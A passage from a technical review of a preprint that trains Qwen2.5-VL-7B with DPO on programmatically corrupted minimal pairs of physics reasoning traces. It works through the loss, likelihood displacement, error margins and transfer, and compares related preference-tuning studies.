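| Transition | Inserts a law from another type of problem, or reverses the predicted effect | 400 |
| Intervention | Gives an action the wrong effect | 400 |
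| Temporal | Swaps the initial and resulting states | 400 |
| Relation | Replaces a spatial relation, e.g. "left of" with "right of" | 304 |
| Unit or scale | Replaces a unit with a commonly confused one, e.g. metres with centimetres | 295 |
| Agreement with the answer | Changes the answer and leaves the trace alone | 295 |
| Force | Reverses a force | 232 |

For the block pulled by two ropes, three of these changes would give the following copies, with the altered part in bold:

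| Version | Initial state | Change | Resulting state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2 kg; 10 N right, 4 N left | Accelerates right | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Force reversed | 2 kg; 10 N **left**, 4 N left | Accelerates right | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Unit changed | 2 kg; 10 **kN** right, 4 N left | Accelerates right | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Answer contradicts trace | 2 kg; 10 N right, 4 N left | Accelerates right | 3 m/s² | **5 m/s²** |

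In the second row, both ropes pull left, yet the block accelerates right. In the third, a force of 10 kilonewtons would accelerate the block at nearly 5,000 metres per second squared. Both copies still have the correct answer, so they are hidden inconsistencies. The last copy has a wrong answer, which an ordinary test would catch. Pairs like this last one make up about 9% of the collection.

Some of the changes don't produce exactly one false claim. Swapping the initial and resulting states rewrites two whole fields. One relation function replaces "on" with "above", but a block on a table is also above it, so the altered copy may still be true. If it is, training on the pair teaches the model to prefer one true statement to another.

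The copies also differ from real errors more generally, because the generator changes one field and leaves the rest, so the copy usually contradicts itself. A model that misreads the 4-newton rope as 6 newtons would probably carry the mistake forward, find a net force of 4 newtons and predict an acceleration of 2. Its trace would be internally consistent but wrong about the picture. Bourigault acknowledges that real errors may be more diffuse than single-field edits.

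The pairs from 120 traces form the training set, and those from the other 80 are used for validation and testing. Bourigault reports 1,920 training pairs, which is exactly 120 times 16. It is unclear whether this count includes the held-out types. If it does, and those types are spread evenly, removing them would leave about 1,400 pairs.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Let $x$ be the image and question, $y^+$ the valid trace and $y^-$ the invalid copy. The loss for one pair is

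$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the whole trace under the model in training, the product of its token probabilities. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely training has made a trace. The difference in the square brackets is the margin, $m$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the scaled margin to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is large when that number is close to 0. The setting $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the reference before the loss levels off.

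When training starts, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Bourigault sets $\beta$ to 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of the valid trace by 2 and lowers that of the copy by 8, the margin is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. But the loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it is also 0.31 if the valid trace's log-probability falls by 5 and the copy's falls by 15.

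Bourigault trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training makes two passes over the pairs in batches of 32, or about 120 updates for 1,920 pairs, and takes two to three hours on four GPUs.

### The gradient through a minimal pair

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right]$$

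The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is 0.5 at the start and drops to 0.27 at a margin of 10, so pairs the model already separates well have less influence.

To see which tokens matter, suppose the two traces share a beginning $b$, differ in one token ($e^+$ or $e^-$), and continue with the same tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$ The log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the difference between the two traces is

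$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e^+\mid x,b)}{\pi_\theta(e^-\mid x,b)} + \sum_j\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,b,e^+,s_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,b,e^-,s_{<j})}$$

The tokens before the differing claim are the same in both traces and follow the same context, so their terms cancel in the loss and its gradient.

The first term comes from the edited token and gives the most direct signal. Both candidates follow the same context, so the model computes one set of scores for the next token. A gradient step raises the score of "right", lowers that of "left" by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged. If "right" starts with a probability of 80%, "left" with 15% and all other tokens together with 5%, changing the two scores by 0.1 each gives about 82.6%, 12.7% and 4.7%.

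The sum includes the later tokens, which are also identical in the two copies but don't cancel because they follow different contexts. In the copy with the reversed force, the words "accelerates right" follow two leftward forces. Training raises the probability of those words after the correct forces relative to their probability after the incorrect ones. Training on the edited token teaches the model to get the direction of the rope's force right, and training on the later tokens teaches it to keep its prediction consistent with the forces it has written. In the original block trace, the prediction was inconsistent with those forces.

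The position of the edit affects what the model can learn from a pair. Changing the initial state changes the context for the long continuation that follows. Changing the answer affects only the end of the trace, so nearly all the other tokens cancel and the model mainly learns to copy its result correctly.

### Why make the traces so similar?

Two separately sampled traces differ in wording, length, order and detail as well as in physics. DPO raises the likelihood of everything that distinguishes the preferred trace, so the model may learn a difference unrelated to validity. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from training models to give long answers with fewer false statements. The more accurate of two answers tends to be shorter because it leaves out false statements, so DPO can teach the model to give much shorter answers.

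A minimal pair largely prevents such shortcuts. Both traces have almost the same length, style and vocabulary, so these features can't explain the preference. Because a program inserts the error, no person or LLM judge has to label the pair. Most tokens appear in both traces and cancel in the loss, so training doesn't reward the model for irrelevant phrases that happen to appear in the better trace.

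However, the control applies only to differences within a pair. All the valid traces come from templates, so they may differ from anything Qwen2.5-VL-7B would write. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier work on factual accuracy consistently found advantages in training a model on its own outputs. Bourigault's generator could combine the two approaches by applying its changes to valid traces that the model wrote, so that each pair would isolate one error in the kind of text the model produces.

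### When both probabilities fall

Minimal pairs are attractive because the two texts are so similar, but that similarity also creates a known risk that DPO will lower the probability of the preferred text along with that of the rejected one. This effect is called likelihood displacement.

Training can make the shared tokens less likely even though they cancel in the loss. The model computes them with the same weights as the edited token, so an update that separates "right" from "left" can also lower their probabilities. Suppose 200 shared tokens each lose 0.05 in log-probability, or about 5% of their probability. The valid trace then becomes roughly 22,000 times less likely. If the copy's log-probability falls by the same amount, the loss doesn't change.

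A short calculation shows when this happens. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the two traces. After a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta^+ = \lVert g^+\rVert^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-, \qquad \Delta^- = g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^-\rVert^2$$

The margin always grows, since $\Delta^+ - \Delta^-$ equals $\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$. But the valid trace becomes less likely whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ exceeds $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. If $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ is 4, $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is 5 and $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ is 8, then $\Delta^+$ is −1 for the valid trace and $\Delta^-$ is −3 for the copy.

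For two unrelated texts, $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ may be small, so the preferred text gains probability. The traces in a minimal pair share most of their tokens, so $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is nearly as large as the gradients' squared lengths, and a small difference decides whether the valid trace gains or loses probability. Both traces can lose probability only if the rejected one has the larger gradient. This is probably common, because an inserted error is often unlikely and unlikely tokens tend to produce larger gradients.

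Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, report the effect in models trained to reason more briefly. Each of their training pairs contains a short correct solution, which is preferred, and a longer one. Training with DPO or SimPO, a variant without a reference model, lowered the probabilities of both solutions and reduced accuracy. They attribute this to the narrow range of the training data and the small edit distance between the two solutions. To explain the mechanism, they cite Yuan and colleagues (2024) on gradient entanglement, the coupling between the two solutions' gradients. The solutions in the ChainPrune pairs were sampled separately, and the rejected one was often at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one. If similarity is the cause, Bourigault's near-identical copies should be more vulnerable.

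The remedy in *ChainPrune* is to add a term that directly rewards the preferred text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The new term raises the valid trace's log-probability by $\lambda\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. In the example above, with $\beta = 0.1$ at the start of training, DPO lowers that log-probability by 0.05, so any $\lambda$ above 0.0125 reverses the fall.

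Pan and colleagues tested the term on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with pairs built according to two earlier methods, Kimi-1.5 and DAST:

| Pairs and training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.8% | 92.4% |
| Kimi-1.5 pairs, DPO | 51.3% | 90.4% |
| Kimi-1.5 pairs, DPO with the added term | 55.8% | 92.8% |
| DAST pairs, SimPO | 53.8% | 91.8% |
| DAST pairs, DPO with the added term | 58.3% | 92.8% |

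The two rows with Kimi-1.5 pairs are the cleaner comparison, because the DAST rows also differ in the basic method. The added term recovered all the lost accuracy on both tests. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain there is between one and two problems, averaged over 16 runs.

In Bourigault's study, the same term would train the model to imitate the valid traces, but the training set has only 120 of them, each repeated in up to 16 pairs. The model might then improve by learning the template's phrasing, which minimal pairs are supposed to rule out. Training a second model on the 120 valid traces alone would show how much imitation contributes.

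Bourigault lists no such term among the training settings and doesn't report the probability of the preferred traces before or after training. The preprint instead reports preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the valid trace higher. This can rise while both traces become less likely. The missing probabilities would be easy to report, since computing the loss already requires them.

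A fall in probability wouldn't necessarily be harmful. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, which might be valid traces in different words, traces with other errors, or text that breaks the required format. Answer accuracy didn't drop after training, which makes a severe collapse unlikely but gives little evidence of where the probability went.

### Corrupted digits and near-correct solutions

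Other researchers have built pairs with different degrees of similarity. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2025) builds the pairs closest to Bourigault's. It splits each solution to a school mathematics problem into steps, then gives the model the question and the correct steps so far. The preferred continuation is the correct next step, and the rejected one is the same step with each digit replaced at random. For example, "The net force is 10 − 4 = 6" might become "The net force is 83 − 1 = 5". The wording stays the same, but several numbers can change at once.

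They compared this with steps written by weaker models. Because a weak model sometimes writes a correct step, they also randomized the digits in its output. The table shows the accuracy of Falcon2-11B after training on GSM8K. AQuA contains algebra questions, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 31.5% | 76.1% |
| Imitation of correct steps | 55.4% | 30.7% | 75.6% |
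| DPO, correct step with random digits | 58.9% | 35.0% | 76.0% |
| DPO, step by Gemma-2B with random digits | 53.7% | 29.9% | 75.9% |
| DPO, step by Llama-7B with random digits | 56.1% | 30.7% | 77.1% |

Changing only the digits gave the best results on both mathematics tests. This favours close pairs, since the weaker models' steps also differ in style and content. On science questions, random digits didn't help, but steps by Llama-7B gave a small gain. A second base model, Mistral-7B, improved from 38.5% to 42.7% on GSM8K with random digits. Lahlou and colleagues scored only final answers, so the study doesn't show whether the models' reasoning became more valid.

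Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built pairs from natural errors in a pool of about 600,000 model-written solutions. A verifier scored each solution for meaning, completeness, order, logic, algebra and final answer. The researchers chose rejected texts that the model was confident about and that resembled correct solutions but contained a serious flaw. This left about 10,000 pairs.

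Training on these pairs raised the scores of three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 1.5 to 1.9 points on MATH and 2.3 to 3.8 on GSM8K. Training on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised their GSM8K scores by only 0.6 to 0.8 points and lowered their MATH scores by 0.8 to 1.1. The near-correct solutions therefore worked better as rejected texts than random incorrect ones.

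Lu and colleagues also gave some pairs more weight than others. A pair's raw weight $r$ increases with the verifier's error score, the model's uncertainty and how surprising the text is to the model. If $\bar r$ is the average in the batch, the final weight is

$$w = 1 + 0.3\left(\frac{r}{\bar r} - 1\right)$$

with limits of 0.5 and 2. A pair with twice the average raw weight counts 1.3 times as much as an average pair, and no pair can fall below 0.7, so the lower limit never applies. The weighting also partly opposes the selection, which favours solutions the model is confident about. Lu and colleagues didn't test the two separately, but such mild weights suggest that most of the gain came from selection.

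### Pairs matched for length

To stop DPO from shortening answers, Chen and colleagues pair sampled answers of similar length. For each question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes ten answers, and an automatic checker measures the share of correct claims in each. The pair with the largest difference in this share goes into the training set if the difference exceeds 10 percentage points and the lengths are within 10% of each other. This yields 3,700 pairs.

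Averaged over six tests, the share of correct claims rose from 45.0% in the original model to 55.9% after imitation training and 67.8% after DPO. The number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5 after imitation training, then rose to 25.7 after DPO. But GPT-4o chose the DPO model's answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% after imitation training alone.

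Length matching thus preserved the amount of detail but not the general quality of the answers. One likely reason is that the training signal ignored relevance. In an early experiment with reinforcement learning, a model asked about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes wrote that it had few details about him, then gave correct facts about immigration law. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy alone, the trained model's win rate against the original was 43.5%. Adding a reward for relevance raised it to 54.4%.

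The two traces in a minimal pair are equally relevant and equally long, so training on the pair doesn't directly reward changing the subject, but it can't teach relevance either. If a model avoids false claims by leaving fields vague, a pair of equally specific traces won't directly penalize the vagueness.

### Are larger differences better?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that seems to count against minimal pairs. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred solution and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. An LLM judge rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual grounding, accurate calculation and step coherence (whether each step follows from the last). The researchers then trained on the pairs with the largest differences in each quality.

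On hard mathematics problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences worked about as well as training on the full set of 16,500. Accuracy was 60% with the full set and within 0.65 points of that with each subset. Training on only 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points over the original model. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for choosing pairs. However, the comparison doesn't include 5,000 pairs chosen at random, so the full set may simply have been larger than necessary.

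In another experiment, the correctness of the final answer mattered surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues took one model's solutions to 3,500 problems and formed pairs covering all four combinations of correct and incorrect for the preferred and rejected solutions. Training on each combination raised average accuracy in mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred solution was incorrect and the rejected one correct. The researchers conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But the result could also mean that part of the gain does not depend on which solution is better. Because the two solutions in a pair differ in many ways, it is hard to tell what a model learns from them.

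Even if training is efficient only when the two traces differ greatly in quality, a minimal pair can still be efficient, because changing one word can do a lot of damage. Reversing a force changes one word and makes the next step contradict it, so the loss of step coherence can be large. Replacing "on" with "above" may do no damage, and a judge might give that trace almost full marks.

This distinction also reconciles the results of Lee and colleagues with those of Lu and colleagues, whose rejected solutions looked nearly correct but had serious flaws. Both results fit the idea that the best pairs differ greatly in soundness, and Lu's suggest that such pairs can still look alike. Researchers could rate the edited copies from Bourigault's generator for step coherence and train on those that lost the most. That would remove harmless edits, though it might also favour glaring contradictions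 over the subtle errors that models make.

Both studies measure only final answers, so they don't show how minimal pairs compare with other designs for reducing hidden inconsistency. Bourigault measures trace validity but trains on only one kind of pair. A direct test would train separate copies of the same model on equal numbers of minimal pairs, length-matched samples or samples with large quality differences, then have people judge whether the traces behind each copy's correct answers are valid.

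## What preference tuning changed and how far it transfers

Bourigault trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the minimal pairs and then had it write one trace per question, as before. HIR fell from 42% to 25%, and accuracy rose slightly. In the table below, the last two rows and all the margins are calculated from the published figures.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Change in points | 95% margin on the change |
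|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42% | 44% | +2 | ±8.8 |
| Valid initial state | 46% | 55% | +9 | ±8.8 |
| Valid change | 30% | 41% | +11 | ±8.4 |
| Trace agrees with answer | 72% | 81% | +9 | ±7.5 |
| HIR over correct answers | 42% | 25% | −17 | ±12.6 |
| Correct with invalid trace, share of all questions | 17.6% | 11.0% | −6.6 | ±6.2 |
| Correct with valid trace, share of all questions | 24.4% | 33.0% | +8.6 | ±8.0 |

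The last row most directly shows the benefit to a user. Of the 8.6 points gained, 2 come from the rise in correct answers and 6.6 from the drop in correct answers with invalid traces. But 59% of the tuned model's traces still lacked a valid change.

The best reranker, which combined the rules with the LLM judge, reached an HIR of 30%. It needed eight traces per question and a judge to read them, while the tuned model generates only one trace. The 5-point difference between the two methods has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it doesn't show which reduces HIR more. Bourigault didn't rerank the tuned model's traces, so we also don't know whether the two gains would add up.

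### Margins of error

The results table omits the number of questions. The percentages, 42% before training and 44% after, are consistent with the 244 examples listed for open models, where 103 and 107 correct answers would round to those figures. They can't come from the 40 synthetic test scenarios alone, because 17 correct answers out of 40 would be 42.5% and 18 would be 45%.

If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ would be

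$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For HIR, only correct answers count, so $n_1$ is 103 and $n_2$ is 107:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.42\times 0.58}{103}+\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{107}} \approx 0.126$$

The true fall in HIR could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Bourigault's headline result is a relative reduction of 41%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. For accuracy, both groups have 244 questions and the margin of error is about 9 points, so the measured gain of 2 points is compatible with a true loss of nearly 7.

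The preprint's margins of at most 2.5 points are too narrow here as well. Bourigault describes a bootstrap that repeatedly draws questions at random from the sample and recalculates each rate, which should give margins of about 6 to 10 points with 244 questions.

As with reranking, a question-by-question comparison could be more precise. Suppose the tuned model gives a correct answer with a valid trace on $b$ questions where the original failed to, and fails on $c$ questions where the original succeeded. With $n$ questions, the margin on the change is

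$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The net gain was about 21 questions. If the tuned model got 31 questions right that the untuned model had missed, and missed 10 that the untuned model had got right, the margin of error would shrink from 8 points to 5. If those counts were 61 and 40, as would be typical for two unrelated sets of answers, it would stay at 8. The per-question results that Bourigault lists among the released files would give the actual counts.

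These margins cover only the choice of questions. Training is also partly random, for example in the order of the pairs, so a second run could give a different model.

### Seen, held-out and natural errors

Bourigault measures transfer by preference accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The tuned model preferred the valid trace in 84% of pairs with perturbation types seen in training, 79% with held-out types and 71% with natural errors. The untuned model scored 58% on the held-out types.

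The improvement from 58% to 79% is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 84% and 79% may not be real. If the held-out types are spread evenly, the test set has about 172 pairs with held-out perturbations and 468 with seen ones, so the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the pairs come from only 40 valid traces and pairs built on the same trace are not independent.

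The held-out types may also closely resemble the ones in training. Bourigault's 25 perturbation functions fall into nine categories, so the model may have trained on one way of corrupting a spatial relation and been tested on another. The test traces also come from the same templates as the training traces. A stricter test would hold out every change to a force, or a whole topic such as circuits. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) gives some reason to expect a larger drop on new topics. It reports that a tuned vision-language model improved at spatial and physical reasoning but generalized little to new physics scenarios.

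Inserting an error by altering one field usually makes a trace contradict itself, which a model can notice without looking at the picture. A natural error may instead be a misreading that the rest of the trace follows consistently, so only the picture reveals it. Testing the tuned model with the pictures removed would show how much of its 79% depends on text alone. Bourigault reports no such test and attributes the drop on natural errors to mistakes that run through several steps and to ambiguous cases.

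The mix of errors in the training pairs also differs from the mix models produce. Classified by the first check each trace failed, faulty changes, states, relations and forces account for 77% of invalid traces across all seven models. These make up only 43% of the generated pairs. A quarter of the pairs swap the initial and resulting states or give an action the wrong effect, and neither error is among the models' four most common failures.

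The 71% on natural errors is harder to interpret than the other two figures. In these pairs, the model wrote the invalid trace, while the valid one is the reference trace, according to an appendix. The two therefore differ in style and length as well as physics. Training used valid traces written from templates, so the tuned model might choose the reference trace because it fits the template. Pairing each invalid trace with a valid one by the same model would remove that cue.

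There is no untuned baseline for natural errors either, so we can't tell how much of the 71% comes from training. The baseline could well be below 50%, because a model tends to assign high probability to text it has written itself. In that case, training would have improved performance on natural errors by more than the 21 points gained on held-out types.

A study of code verifiers found a similar decline. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tested a verifier trained with reinforcement learning on incorrect programs that differed more and more from those in its training:

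| Source of the errors | Bourigault: valid trace preferred | *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*: incorrect program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Types used in training | 84% | 91% |
| Held-out types | 79% | 84% |
| A generator excluded from training | Not tested | 79% |
| Natural errors | 71% | 74% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the pattern is comparable. In the code study, the natural errors were incorrect repairs by independent systems, and the researchers kept the underlying problems the same. This makes it more likely that the decline comes from the type of error rather than from harder problems.

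One remedy is to add natural errors to the training data. *SAFE* (2026) compares a verifier trained only on inserted errors with one also trained on difficult cases collected from its earlier failures. On questions that require several facts, the extra cases raised performance by 2.9 points on average and by 4.2 on the hardest collection. The equivalent for Bourigault's method would be to collect invalid traces from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and repair each with as few edits as possible, producing minimal pairs around natural errors.

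Training on more inserted errors of the same kind may not help. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the policy DPO learns generally depends on how the training pairs were sampled, even with unlimited data. The exception is when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each text has a score and the probability of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Bourigault's pairs don't fit this model exactly, because the valid trace is always preferred and finite scores can't produce a probability of 1.

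Even a close match between inserted and natural errors may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examined 100 traces in which a model had made calculation errors while multiplying. The roughly 100,000 incorrect steps used in training covered nearly all of these errors, often exactly, but training on them still failed to make models correct themselves. Self-correction is a different goal from Bourigault's, but the study shows that a model can train on its own typical mistakes without learning to deal with them when it writes.

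### Choosing a valid trace and writing one

The tuned model preferred the valid trace in about 80% of edited pairs, but only 41% of its own traces had a valid change. This gap is possible because each pair has only two candidates, while the model can write many different descriptions in its own traces. Suppose it gives "right" a probability of 40%, "left" 25%, and other wrong or vague descriptions 35%. It ranks "right" above "left" but writes something other than "right" 60% of the time.

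The difference grows with the length of the trace. If a trace contains ten claims and the model independently gets each one right 90% of the time, about 35% of its traces will be entirely correct. When the model writes its own trace, an early mistake also becomes part of the context for everything that follows, whereas in a minimal pair everything before the edited claim is correct.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* tests separately how training affected the model's ability to write repairs and its ability to select them. An untrained model that both wrote and selected repairs solved 31.9% of the problems. Replacing only the selector with the trained version raised this to 36.5%, and replacing only the writer raised it to 38.5%. Training therefore improved both abilities, and each improvement helped without the other.

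Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, compare what a model is likely to write with what it judges to be correct. The first score is the probability the model assigns to a text, and the second comes from its "Yes" or "No" answer when asked whether the text is correct. They measured how well each score separates correct from incorrect responses using the AUROC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one.

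On requests such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders, the probability Gemma-2-9b-it assigned to a text had an AUROC of 57.5%, only slightly better than guessing, while the model's yes/no judgments reached 78.4%. Much of this gap arises because probability also reflects how common a text is. A model is much more likely to write "heart attack" than "myocardial infarction", even when both are correct.

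To correct for this, Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a rational agent that is unsure which responses are correct. Let $p_V$ be its confidence that response $y$ is correct. Its probability of giving $y$ when asked for a correct response, $p_G$, is $p_V$ multiplied by how often it would choose $y$ if it believed $y$ to be correct. Its probability of giving $y$ when asked for an incorrect response, $p_{G'}$, is $1-p_V$ multiplied by how often it would choose $y$ if it believed $y$ to be incorrect. If these two choice rates are about equal, dividing gives

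$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} \approx \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}$$

Suppose a model has to name a noble gas. It is 95% sure that oganesson is one but would name it only 0.1% of the time, because the element is obscure. It gives hydrogen, which isn't a noble gas, a 10% chance of being one and would name it 20% of the time. Then $p_G$ is about 0.1% for oganesson and 2% for hydrogen, so ranking by raw probability puts the wrong answer first. The corrected ratios are 19 for oganesson and about 0.11 for hydrogen, so ranking by them puts oganesson first.

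The researchers estimate $p_{G'}$ by asking the model for an incorrect response, or replace it with the probability of the text without the question. The second method raised Gemma-2-9b-it's AUROC from 57.5% to 81.0% without any training. They then trained models so that corrected probability would rank responses in the same order as the models' own yes/no judgments. In the main comparison, this raised the AUROC from 78.2% to 85.1% and the correlation between the two scores from 0.36 to 0.63. The test had only 20 prompts.

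This correction would change little for Bourigault's minimal pairs, because the two traces share nearly all their words. It could matter a great deal for natural errors, where the model's own trace and the reference trace may differ greatly in how common their wording is. The untuned model's score of 58% implies that Bourigault compared plain probabilities, or something close to them. The DPO loss uses the change in probability since before training, which would be zero for every trace from an untuned model, so every pair would tie.

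Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fixed sets of responses and did not show that the answers a model writes improve. Bourigault measured the traces that the tuned model wrote, so the results in the first table are stronger evidence for the method than any preference accuracy.

Preference scores can improve while other abilities decline. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$. The study compared the preference margin at the end of training with results on fixed tests, including three logic tests that check whether a model gives a correct completion a higher probability than an incorrect one. For LLaMA-2-7B, larger margins went with lower logic scores (a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 settings), but for Mistral-7B the correlation was +0.27.

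The overall correlation for Mistral-7B does not hold across every setting. The largest margin, 8.3, occurred at a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value Bourigault uses, but the logic score there was −0.38. At a $\beta$ of 0.012, the margin was only 4.5 and the logic score was +0.15, so choosing the model with the largest margin would have meant worse performance on logic. However, there were only three logic tests, so one unusual item can dominate the average. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, for example, the three scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62.

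Preference accuracy measures which trace ranks higher and the margin measures by how much, but both can improve even if the reasoning does not. In Bourigault's run, preference accuracy and the share of valid changes rose together. They might not with a different $\beta$ or model, but Bourigault tested neither.

### Missing comparisons

The most important missing control is ordinary fine-tuning on the valid traces alone. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's gains depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses and less on that of the rejected ones. If this holds for physical traces, the deliberate errors might add little.

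Rodriguez and colleagues include this kind of control. On Python exercises, fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-9B on correct solutions and yes/no labels raised the AUROC from 65.7% to 94.1%, while the better version of their own method reached 88.9%. For Gemma-4-31b-it, however, their method reached 94.2% and fine-tuning reached 84.5%. Without the control, both results would have looked like successes for the new method.

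Lee and colleagues saw gains even when the preferred solutions were incorrect, so a run with the preferred and rejected traces swapped at random would also help. If HIR still fell, the correct labels couldn't be the whole explanation.

Repeated runs are necessary because results can vary greatly between them. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B five times with different random seeds at $\beta = 0.006$, and the logic scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13. The positive scores that the study highlights are between +0.04 and +0.16, so a single run can't establish them. LLaMA-2-7B's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Nobody knows whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results under Bourigault's training vary as much as Mistral-7B's or as little as LLaMA-2-7B's.

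The published results also don't show whether the gains extend beyond synthetic diagrams. The 244 questions may consist of 194 items from external collections and 50 synthetic diagrams, though the preprint doesn't give this breakdown. If so, improvement on the 50 diagrams could account for the entire net gain of 21 questions. At least 10 of those diagrams would have to come from outside the test set, which has only 40 scenarios. If Bourigault drew the 50 at random from all 200 scenarios, the model would have trained on about 30 of them. Separate results for each source would show where the gain came from, and Bourigault lists such breakdowns among the released files.

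Bourigault's preprint reports results on external question collections for the seven original models but not for the tuned model. The original models' average share of valid traces was 51% on synthetic diagrams, 44% on external physics questions and 43% on external science questions. These figures show how the measurement carries over to other pictures.

A replication would take little compute. One training run takes 8 to 12 GPU-hours, so five runs with different seeds would take 40 to 60, and five fine-tuning runs on valid traces alone should take no more. Neither a revised preprint nor an independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

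## Whether consistency costs accuracy

Bourigault's tuned model was about as accurate as before, but the margin of 9 points is too wide to show whether its gain in consistency cost any correct answers. Larger studies give a clearer picture. Most of them measure agreement, i.e. whether the trace leads to the answer that the model gives. For the block question, whose correct answer is 3, outputs fall into four groups:

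| | Trace leads to the chosen answer | Trace leads to another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Calculates 3, picks 3 | Calculates 5, picks 3 |
| Wrong answer | Calculates 5, picks 5 | Calculates 3, picks 5 |

The block trace with the false direction belongs in the top left cell, since agreement doesn't require a valid trace.

Training can raise agreement between a model's trace and its answer in several ways. If the correct answer is 3, for example, training can correct the trace of a model that calculated 5 but picked 3. Accuracy on that question stays the same, though better reasoning may also correct some wrong answers on other questions. Training can also change the answer to fit the trace, which helps a model that calculated 3 and picked 5 but harms one that calculated 5 and picked 3. Or it can teach the model to write a trace that supports a wrong answer, which doesn't change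 accuracy but makes the error harder to notice because the trace and answer no longer conflict.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs on PuzzleVQA, a collection of visual patterns with a missing element, by whether the answer was correct and whether the trace agreed with it. After training on answers alone, 62.55% of outputs were correct with an agreeing trace, and 12.90% were correct with a trace that led to another answer or to none. Another 20.95% were wrong with an agreeing trace, and 3.60% were wrong with a disagreeing one. If the model had always followed its trace, the 12.90% would have become wrong and at most the 3.60% could have become correct, so accuracy would have fallen by at least 9.3 points.

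Two studies of the same model disagree on whether making its answers follow its reasoning would raise accuracy. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested Video-R1-7B on MMVU, a collection of expert-level video questions. They found correct reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of outputs and wrong reasoning with a correct answer in only 2.5%, so following the reasoning could have raised accuracy by up to 16 points. Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R2*, tested the same model on the same collection, and their figures imply that the reasoning disagreed with a correct answer in about 10% of outputs and with a wrong answer in about 9%. Huang and colleagues judged whether the reasoning was correct, while Maaz and colleagues checked only whether its conclusion matched the answer,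 which may explain the difference.

### Training on answers alone

All of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of outputs, and each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

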